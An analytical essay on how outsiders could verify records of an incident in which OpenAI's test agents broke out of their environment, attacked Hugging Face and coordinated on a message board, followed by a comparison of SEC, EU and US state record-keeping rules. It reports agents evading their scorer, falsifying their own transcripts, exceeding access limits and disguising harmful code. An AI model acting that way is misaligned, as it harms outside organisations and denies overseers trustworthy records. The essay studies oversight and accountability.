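The working rules under a published policy change more often than the policy itself. According to OpenAI's technical report on the break-in, the restrictions on its test environments varied with the task. Some agents were meant to have no internet access, while others could browse a little or install software. OpenAI tightened the restrictions on 5 and 6 July, after agents had taken over an internal server that supplied software packages, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. A claim that "the agents ran under the approved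 restrictions" could mean different things for the same test on 4 July and 8 July. To judge the claim, a reviewer would need the settings for each run.

The published rules may also differ from the ones in use. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through a specified flaw. After reading the ExploitGym paper, many of them expected the scorer to check that they had used the right flaw, and they worked hard to get round that check. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt understand that OpenAI never ran this check (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR and Redwood, 2026). An outsider who relied on the paper would also have expected it, just as readers of Grok's published prompts could be wrong about which instructions Grok was following.

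### Two companies' records of one attack

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July. The company had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, and believed that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack.

OpenAI's software had been saving detailed transcripts of those agents' attack for about a week, but the company had not checked them and, by its own account, noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July. It then asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and this was how OpenAI found out that its own agents were responsible.

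OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted its staff, who traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July a second alert led them to the compromised server. By then they knew that agents were leaving one another messages, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what this meant. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. The admissions are embarrassing, which is a reason to believe them, but outsiders can't tell whether the list of warnings is complete.

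The evidence was divided as follows:

| Record | Who made it | Who held it | What METR and Redwood received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning | OpenAI's software | OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts |
| The agents' message board | The agents | OpenAI | About 1.2 million entries, containing over 70,000 messages and files |
| OpenAI's infrastructure data | OpenAI's systems | OpenAI | No direct access, but they could request extracts |
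| Activity on Hugging Face's platform | Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face | Hugging Face's published timeline |
| Logs on an outside computing service that the agents used | The agents | Hugging Face recovered them | Hugging Face's published timeline |

For anyone who doubts OpenAI, the most important records are the agents' logs on the outside service and Hugging Face's own platform logs. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July from the agents' logs and matched them with its platform logs. Schneier (2026) quotes this reconstruction in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The two sets of logs would show that the attack took place even if OpenAI had lost every transcript.

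They also gave the reviewers something to compare with OpenAI's data. Hugging Face reports that it shut the agents out on 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the transcripts lost access at that time. A fuller check would try to match all 17,600 actions with the transcripts in both directions, as the checker did with the refunds.

But Hugging Face could not establish from its own records why the agents did it. It inferred that they wanted to steal the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning in the transcripts and concluded that most were trying to learn how the scorer worked. Only OpenAI held the evidence for that conclusion, and it consists of what the agents wrote about themselves.

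Other organisations may have no comparable records. OpenAI reports that the agents also attacked one other service and used exposed credentials belonging to users of several services. An organisation that failed to notice an intrusion depends on OpenAI to discover and disclose it. OpenAI also says the incident did not affect its customers' data, but the evidence for that is in OpenAI's own systems. It says it has no evidence linking the July attack to a repository that agents in a separate experiment created on Hugging Face in May. That would be easier to check, because Hugging Face could look for a link in its own logs.

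### How the reviewers tested for missing transcripts

OpenAI selected the first transcripts it gave the reviewers by searching for signs of the intrusion. The reviewers received about 80 of these when they arrived at its offices at the end of July, followed by about 200 more. They wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions, largely because they didn't know what was missing.

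To check how complete the transcripts were, the reviewers compared them with the message board. They picked 100 messages at random, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They found the writers of only three of the 15. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. OpenAI estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

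OpenAI invited the reviewers back in mid-August and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. A simple text search had selected every ExploitGym transcript that mentioned the message board's location, so OpenAI's staff no longer had to decide which agents were relevant. The reviewers sampled another 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them and six more only to an agent in the set, leaving one unexplained.

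From this, the reviewers estimated that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. The estimate is reasonable, because if 5% of the messages had come from missing agents, a sample of 100 would contain at most one such message only about 4% of the time. Many transcripts had gaps, though, so the reviewers thought the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the activity.

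The extra transcripts changed the findings as well as the confidence in them. The reviewers discovered only during this third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts.

Both records came from OpenAI, so the comparison still could not reveal anything missing from both. The text search would have missed an agent that attacked Hugging Face without ever using the board, although OpenAI's earlier selection might have caught it. The agents also communicated in other places. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that passed through the package server, and the reviewers thought this plausible but did not examine it carefully.

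The reviewers knew much less about June. The agreed period began on 26 June, but virtually all the data came from 7 July or later, and they saw just one transcript from before 6 July. OpenAI told them that it had switched to a new server on 6 July, which erased the messages on the earlier board, and that they were missing no critical steps. OpenAI also wrote in its own report that it had preserved the old server's storage. Some of the June messages may therefore still exist, and a later reviewer could ask for them.

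### Could the agents have altered the evidence?

Unlike the agent in the refund example, OpenAI's agents had an interest in what their logs contained. They believed a scorer would read their transcripts, so many of them looked for ways to hide that they had cheated.

At least 96 of the transcripts, over 7%, contain results that an agent had falsified. Every case that Wijk and colleagues found was a small and obvious experiment. They think their search missed some, and they acknowledge that a good enough forgery might leave no trace in the transcript. They argue that if such forgeries existed, they would have expected to see some of middling quality too, and they saw none. They also found no agent that had managed to change an earlier part of its real transcript.

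The message board was exposed to tampering for longer. Agents had gained administrator access to the computers running the package server by 19 July, and OpenAI did not copy the messages until 20 July. The reviewers think it unlikely that agents altered the board, because the attempts they saw had failed and the agents had little reason to try. But the reviewers had no transcripts from those last days, so they could not check.

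The transcripts did not give a time for each action, so the reviewers had to work out the order of events. They estimated the times from moments when an agent looked up the date or received a dated reply, and tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved for them.

*The agents used better integrity primitives*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that neither OpenAI nor the reviewers can prove that the transcripts are complete and unaltered. It contrasts this with the agents' own precautions. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had published public keys and the board contained 429 signed messages, which other agents could check for impersonation. The post recommends that software beyond the agents' reach should sign each transcript entry and link the entries in a hash chain.

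As with the retailer's signed log, that would have made old entries much harder for the agents to change, but not for OpenAI, which would have held the key. It would have prevented false new entries only if the signing software could detect which command had actually run. The post's claim that nothing about the evidence can be verified is too strong, because Hugging Face can confirm the actions that reached its systems.

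### An AI model as the reader

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the reviewers spent only six days at OpenAI. They read selected passages themselves and gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran the same model.

The AI model that the reviewers used to help with their analysis was unreliable. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the reviewers took some time to notice. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had submitted harmful code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the reviewers asked another agent to re-examine the case, it suggested that the third agent's account might have been too harsh. Wijk and colleagues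 saw no evidence that the model was lying to them, but they doubt they would have detected it.

These problems are consistent with what Dai and colleagues found when they asked AI models to spot altered records, and the records in that study were far shorter. Commenters on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, asked whether the reviewers could have used a model from another developer. That would have been a sensible precaution. Two models can miss the same things, but their disagreements would have shown the reviewers which passages to read themselves.

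### Who set the terms?

The reviewers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, their efforts at concealment and their collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the design of ExploitGym contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent another attack.

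The seven questions did not include whether OpenAI had followed its safety policy. The findings could help contradict a specific claim, such as that the test environment had kept every agent off the internet, but they can't support a general claim of compliance.

OpenAI also claims in its report that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the attack. Wijk and colleagues think it likely that the filters OpenAI had switched off for the test would have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing this was outside their remit. An independent reviewer could test it by running the July transcripts through the version of the guardrails in use at the time.

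METR took no payment for the review, in line with its usual policy. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, and the reviewers could hardly have done the work without it.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. It also limited METR to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report to OpenAI had contained over 100. In return, METR could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without acknowledgement, and it stated that OpenAI had not. This is useful because readers can rely on METR's word about the deletions instead of OpenAI's, although they still can't see what was deleted.

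Wijk and colleagues also say they knew while writing that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argued that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", since OpenAI controlled the deletions and could decline to invite the reviewers next time. The concern about future access is justified. But the reviewers told OpenAI that its first selections were inadequate, OpenAI provided more, and the published report describes the gaps and the falsified transcripts. Another reader thought the report had many limits but was still much better than the company's account alone.

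However, OpenAI drew on the review when writing its own report, according to Greenblatt (2026), who summarised the review for Redwood under the same title. The two reports are therefore not independent sources that confirm each other. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had not agreed to confirm it. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that it had also hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding of the attack, but that announcement is OpenAI's own account of CrowdStrike's role.

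### When the outsider sees events first-hand

METR and Redwood arrived more than two weeks after the attack. They couldn't use the research model behind roughly 95% of the activity because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either. The reviewers could study what the model had done, but they couldn't test how it would behave under different instructions.

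An outside body that runs its own tests is in a better position because it chooses the instructions, watches the model respond and keeps the log, so it doesn't have to rely on the developer's account. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models, and Wijk and colleagues link to its incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cybersecurity testing. Such a body may still depend on the developer for access to the model and for assurance that it is the same model the developer uses. Its log also can't show what happened in a test that someone else ran. The maintainers of ExploitGym designed the test that OpenAI's agents were taking, but Hugging Face notes in the timeline Schneier quotes that OpenAI ran it on its own infrastructure without their involvement.

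METR wants companies to log incidents of this kind systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The company would still decide what counted as an incident. OpenAI's staff looked into the 27 June alert and decided the test could continue, so they might never have logged it as an incident. A reviewer should also be able to see the alerts that staff dismissed.

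In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. An evaluator at OpenAI in June might have seen that alert as it arrived and asked for the agents' messages while the first board still existed. How much she could do would depend on her agreement with the company. If staff chose which logs she saw, working inside the company would help her little. If the company paid her or could end her access at will, she would have a reason to be cautious. If it had to approve whatever she published, people outside the company might never hear of her concerns. The commenter who objected to OpenAI's control over the July review wanted a neutral body with editorial independence and the kind of access that US transport-accident investigators have, and thought this might require legislation.

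An embedded evaluator could also protect evidence before anyone knew it mattered, by hashing the transcripts and server data at the end of each day and storing the hash outside the company. If someone had done this from 8 July, the reviewers could have tested whether the agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it.

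## What do current rules require of the record's keeper?

OpenAI could decide whether to invite METR and Redwood, which transcripts to show them first and which questions to leave out. A law can take some of those decisions away from the keeper. To see how far existing and proposed rules do so, it helps to ask the same five questions about each:

1. Who writes the record?
2. Who holds it?
3. Who may check it?
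4. Does the keeper have to record which version of the rules applied?
5. Does anything outside the keeper's control test whether the record is complete?

An organisation's duties also fall into three kinds. A duty to keep requires it to make and store records. A duty to disclose requires it to hand records over or publish an account of what it did. A duty to be checked requires it to let someone else test that account. The retailer could meet the first two with its three-entry log. Only a check could reveal R4, and only if the checker could get a record such as the payment processor's list.

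### Broker-dealers and Rule 17a-4

Broker-dealers are firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Rule 17a-4 of the SEC, the US securities regulator, governs how they preserve their records. The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) gives a firm with electronic records two options: storage that nobody can overwrite or erase, or an audit trail, which is a time-stamped history of every change and deletion from which the firm can recreate the original record. If the retailer followed this rule, its records would still contain the original figure after an administrator changed R3 from $150 to $90.

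Some in the industry wanted a looser standard that required only "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because its two options require firms to be able to produce the original record, which examiners can test.

Firms complained that unalterable storage was expensive and hard to search. The SEC acknowledged that its staff typically accept copies from a firm's everyday systems, which saves everyone time, and turn to the unalterable version only when they have reason to suspect that someone has changed a record.

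The rule also requires the system to automatically check the "completeness and accuracy" of its processes for storing records. Like a hash chain, this check can't reveal a trade that the firm's software never recorded. Examiners may still find such a trade, because the other party will normally have a record of it, but Rule 17a-4 doesn't provide for comparing the two parties' records.

The SEC's requirements for keeping old versions of a firm's rules are better than most. Another part of Rule 17a-4 requires firms to keep their compliance manuals, including every revision, until three years after the firm stops using them. An examiner can therefore find the in-house rules that applied on the day of a trade.

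Someone must also promise in writing to give regulators the records if the firm fails to do so. FINRA's *Exchange Act Rule 17a-4 Amendments* (2022) shows that firms with only electronic records once needed an independent third party to make this promise. One of the firm's senior executives may now make it instead. The SEC had proposed to drop the third party, but kept it as an option. When an executive signs, regulators have a named person to hold to the promise. But the executive's promise is less useful if the whole firm refuses to cooperate, when regulators would most need an outsider with access.

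### Surprise examinations after Madoff

Bernard Madoff's firm held its clients' assets and sent them statements showing trades it had never made. According to Reinhart's *SEC Amends Custody Rules for Registered Investment Advisers*, the SEC cited his fraud and the one at Stanford International Bank when it proposed to tighten its custody rule for investment advisers.

Under the earlier rule, an adviser could send clients their account statements itself if an independent accountant verified the assets in a surprise visit each year, as Chapman and Cutler explain. The amendments of December 2009 changed this in three ways:

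- The adviser must have reason to believe that the custodian, such as a bank, sends statements directly to clients.
- An adviser with custody of client assets must generally have an annual surprise examination by an independent accountant.
- If the adviser or a related company acts as the custodian, an outside accountant must also report on its internal controls. The SEC requires this accountant to be one that the PCAOB, the audit regulator, regularly inspects.

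Among existing rules, those for investment advisers come closest to giving the checker a second, independently written record. The adviser keeps its own books, while the custodian keeps a separate record and sends its figures directly to the client, who also knows how much she paid in. An accountant who arrives unannounced gives the adviser less time to alter the books or borrow assets to cover a shortfall.

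The protection is weaker when the adviser and the custodian belong to the same group, because the same people could falsify both records. The rule therefore adds the report on controls. One exception is that an adviser to a pooled fund can satisfy the surprise examination requirement through the fund's annual audit (Ropes & Gray, *SEC Adopts Final Amendments to the Custody Rule Under the Advisers Act*, 2010).

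The examination tests whether the assets exist, not whether the adviser's investment policy allowed their purchase, so the accountant doesn't need to know which version of the policy applied.

### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The EU's AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for uses listed in its Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and systems that are part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The refund agent would probably fall outside both groups, but an agent that screens job applicants would normally be covered.

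Article 12 requires these systems to be designed to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logging must help people spot risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

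Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control. Article 26(6) places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Under Article 21, an authority with a good reason can ask the provider for access to the logs that the provider controls.

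According to Zhao, the 2026 amendments to the Act delayed the requirements on high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

The Act also requires providers to show, through conformity assessments, that their systems meet its requirements. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares these assessments with independent audits. The comparison fits less well for most Annex III systems, including hiring tools, because their providers assess themselves under Article 43 without an outside body. The providers' technical documentation must identify the system's version, but the three logging articles don't require the employer to record which version of its own hiring policy the agent was meant to apply.

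### Does Article 12 require logs that a stranger can check?

*Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on the Apply AI Alliance forum, argues that Article 12 requires records that an outsider can believe without having to believe the operator, although the post accepts that the article "reads like a storage clause".

Article 12 doesn't mention signatures, copies held by outsiders, or a way to verify logs without the operator's help. Article 15 requires protection against unauthorised third parties who try to alter how a system behaves, but the company that keeps the log isn't an unauthorised third party. An employer could probably satisfy the three logging articles with an ordinary database that its own administrators can edit.

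The best argument for the post's reading is the requirement that logs make the system traceable to a degree appropriate to its purpose. A regulator might decide that an editable log isn't good enough for some purposes. But regulators and courts would have to adopt that interpretation, and even then it wouldn't require a second record of the same events.

In the post's example, a dispute arises eighteen months after the agent acted. If six months counts as an appropriate period and no other law requires longer, the employer may lawfully have deleted the log a year before the dispute. The post makes a sound case for what a useful log should contain, but it doesn't describe companies' legal duties.

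Technical standards may fill in some of the detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international project on logging by AI systems, and the draft European standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. European standards are voluntary, but a provider that follows one the EU has formally recognised is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. In September 2026, Zhao said standards bodies were still drafting guidance on logging. The drafts Zhao examined covered what a system should record, but not which records would settle a particular claim.

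### When the Commission can ask questions and run tests

The Act treats general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, separately. Under Article 91, a developer must give the European Commission, on request, its documentation and any further information needed to assess compliance. The developer writes the documents, holds them and chooses what to send, although it risks a fine if the information is incorrect, incomplete or misleading.

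Article 92 also requires providers to let the Commission's AI Office, or independent experts it appoints, evaluate the model if the information is insufficient or there may be a serious risk across the EU. The Office can request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both powers.

An evaluator who runs her own tests, as the UK's AI Security Institute does, doesn't need the developer's account of the results. But to learn what the model did in July, or whether the developer's staff followed their safety policy that month, she would have to rely on Article 91 and the developer's records.

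### Illinois will require an annual audit

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require third-party audits of AI developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The law, SB 315, requires these audits of companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

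From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires such a company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The company must also hire an independent auditor every year to report whether it has "substantially complied" with this part of the Act. The auditor therefore has to consider whether the company followed its own policy, a question that METR and Redwood's agreement with OpenAI did not cover.

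The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must receive all the material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may protect its secrets by restricting note-taking, forbidding copying and making the auditor work at the developer's offices.

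Under these restrictions, an auditor who leaves with no copies can't show that a file has changed since she read it. A sensible compromise would be to let her take a hash of each file.

A bigger weakness is that the Act imposes no general duty to keep test results or agents' transcripts. The developer must keep the full audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, and information redacted from published documents for five years. But an auditor in 2029 could find that the developer had deleted the logs of the test she wanted to examine. She could criticise the deletion in her assessment of the developer's internal controls, but she couldn't recover the logs.

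The public and the state see less than the auditor does. The developer sends the state a redacted report and publishes a redacted copy, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving the audit. The developer decides what to redact, but the Act limits the permitted reasons and requires it to explain redactions where it can. DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to see the unredacted report. However, the Act exempts unredacted reports the state holds from public-records requests, so its drafters seem to have expected the state to obtain one sometimes.

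Under the Act, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. It can apply the change before publishing it, so for up to a month outsiders could be judging its conduct by rules it had already replaced. The auditor should ask for the exact time each version took effect, and for evidence of that time from outside the company.

### What could expose an omission in Illinois?

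The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practice. In a financial audit, that would include testing the client's records for completeness and often asking third parties for confirmation. The Act doesn't specify the equivalent for an AI developer or require the auditor to compare the developer's logs with anyone else's.

The Act also lets employees who work on serious safety incidents report suspected violations to the state, and it forbids the developer from retaliating against them. Members of the public can report what the Act calls critical safety incidents, so an organisation such as Hugging Face could send the state its own account of an attack. These reports can reveal facts that the developer left out, but only if somebody has noticed them.

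Developers must report such incidents themselves within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one occurred. The definition is narrow. For example, nobody was hurt in the July attack on Hugging Face, as far as the published accounts show. Had the Act's reporting rules applied, the attack would probably have qualified only if an AI model had deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would have had to judge this first, using transcripts that nobody else had seen.

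### California, New York and the White House

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report on their models. Every three months, they must normally also send the state their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework.

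An earlier draft of California's law would have required annual third-party audits starting in 2030, a date chosen to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law does not include that requirement. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no audit requirement either, as Cooley points out. Both laws mainly require developers to disclose information. This makes it easier to hold developers to their published promises, but neither law requires an outside check on whether they kept them.

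Two other California bills would have encouraged a market for outside checks, but neither would have required every large developer to undergo an audit. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI developers, and certified developers would have received some legal protection. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. In July 2026, DLA Piper still described the Illinois law as the only AI law in the US with a third-party audit requirement. It also reported a draft federal bill under which the government would license audit organisations, and a Virginia law directing officials to study the idea.

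On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that withholds a document from its auditor breaks its commitment but not the law. The accord also seems unlikely to replace the Illinois audit, because Illinois will let developers comply through an equivalent federal measure only if that measure requires independent audits.

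### How much do penalties help?

A company that could be fined for lying about its compliance has a reason to tell the truth that it wouldn't have in an ordinary advertisement. A checker can therefore give the company's own account some weight, and can reasonably think it less likely that the company left something out on purpose.

The strength of that reason depends on the chance of being caught. In Illinois, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Suppose a developer knows that it has broken its framework. If it admits the breach, it might pay $1 million. If it denies the breach and the state finds out, it might pay $1 million for the breach and, if the false statement counts as a later violation, $3 million more. At these maximum penalties, lying has a lower expected cost than admitting the breach whenever the chance that the state finds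 out is below 25%, because 25% of $4 million is $1 million.

This calculation leaves out lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation, which could easily matter more than the fine. But these also depend on somebody discovering the lie. If the company wrote and holds all the evidence, *p* may be very low. It would be higher if another company held a second record, an employee were willing to speak or an auditor were determined. Penalties therefore work best alongside outside evidence and are a poor substitute for it.

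The sums are also small for the companies concerned. The Illinois audit applies to companies with revenue above $500 million, for which a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of revenue. California's maximum is also $1 million, reduced from $10 million in late amendments, according to another analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. By contrast, Article 101 of the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a developer of a general-purpose model that gives the Commission misleading information.

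Illinois and California both exempt false statements that a company made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. This is fair, since a fine can't deter a company from a mistake it doesn't know it is making. But it means fines do little to prevent an honest omission like R4.

Fines can discourage good record-keeping, because a company fined for each violation in its log has a reason to log less unless it is also fined for missing records. The SEC's approach is better here because a broker-dealer commits a violation simply by losing or overwriting a record it had to keep, and the regulator doesn't have to prove what the record contained. An Illinois prosecutor who suspects a false statement would have to prove it from whatever records the developer chose to keep.

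That prosecutor is also the only person who can seek the Illinois penalties. Wilson Sonsini note that private parties can't sue under the Illinois Act, and that New York's law has the same bar. If an AI agent attacked a company, the company would need another legal basis to sue before it could use the courts to demand the developer's logs.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Main duty | Who writes and holds the record | Who may check it | Must the keeper record rule versions? | Outside test of completeness |
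|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Keep and disclose | The broker-dealer, sometimes on another company's servers | The SEC, industry regulators and state regulators | Yes, through old compliance manuals | None in the rule itself |
| SEC custody rule | Be checked | The adviser keeps its books, and the custodian keeps its own record | An independent accountant, and clients who receive the custodian's statements | No | Yes, for client assets |
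| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Keep, and disclose on request | The provider and the deployer | Public authorities | The system's version, but not the deployer's own policy | None in the logging articles |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Disclose, and be checked if the Commission decides to | The developer keeps its documents, and the AI Office records its own tests | The Commission and experts it appoints | Not under Articles 91 and 92 | Only for how the model behaves when tested |
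| Illinois SB 315 | Disclose, and be checked every year from 2028 | The developer | An independent auditor, while the state gets a redacted report | Must publish material changes within 30 days | Possible, but the Act doesn't specify one |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Disclose | The developer | The state can enforce, but there is no regular audit | Through the published framework | None required |
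| White House accord | A voluntary promise to be checked | The companies | An external auditor | No binding duty | No binding duty |
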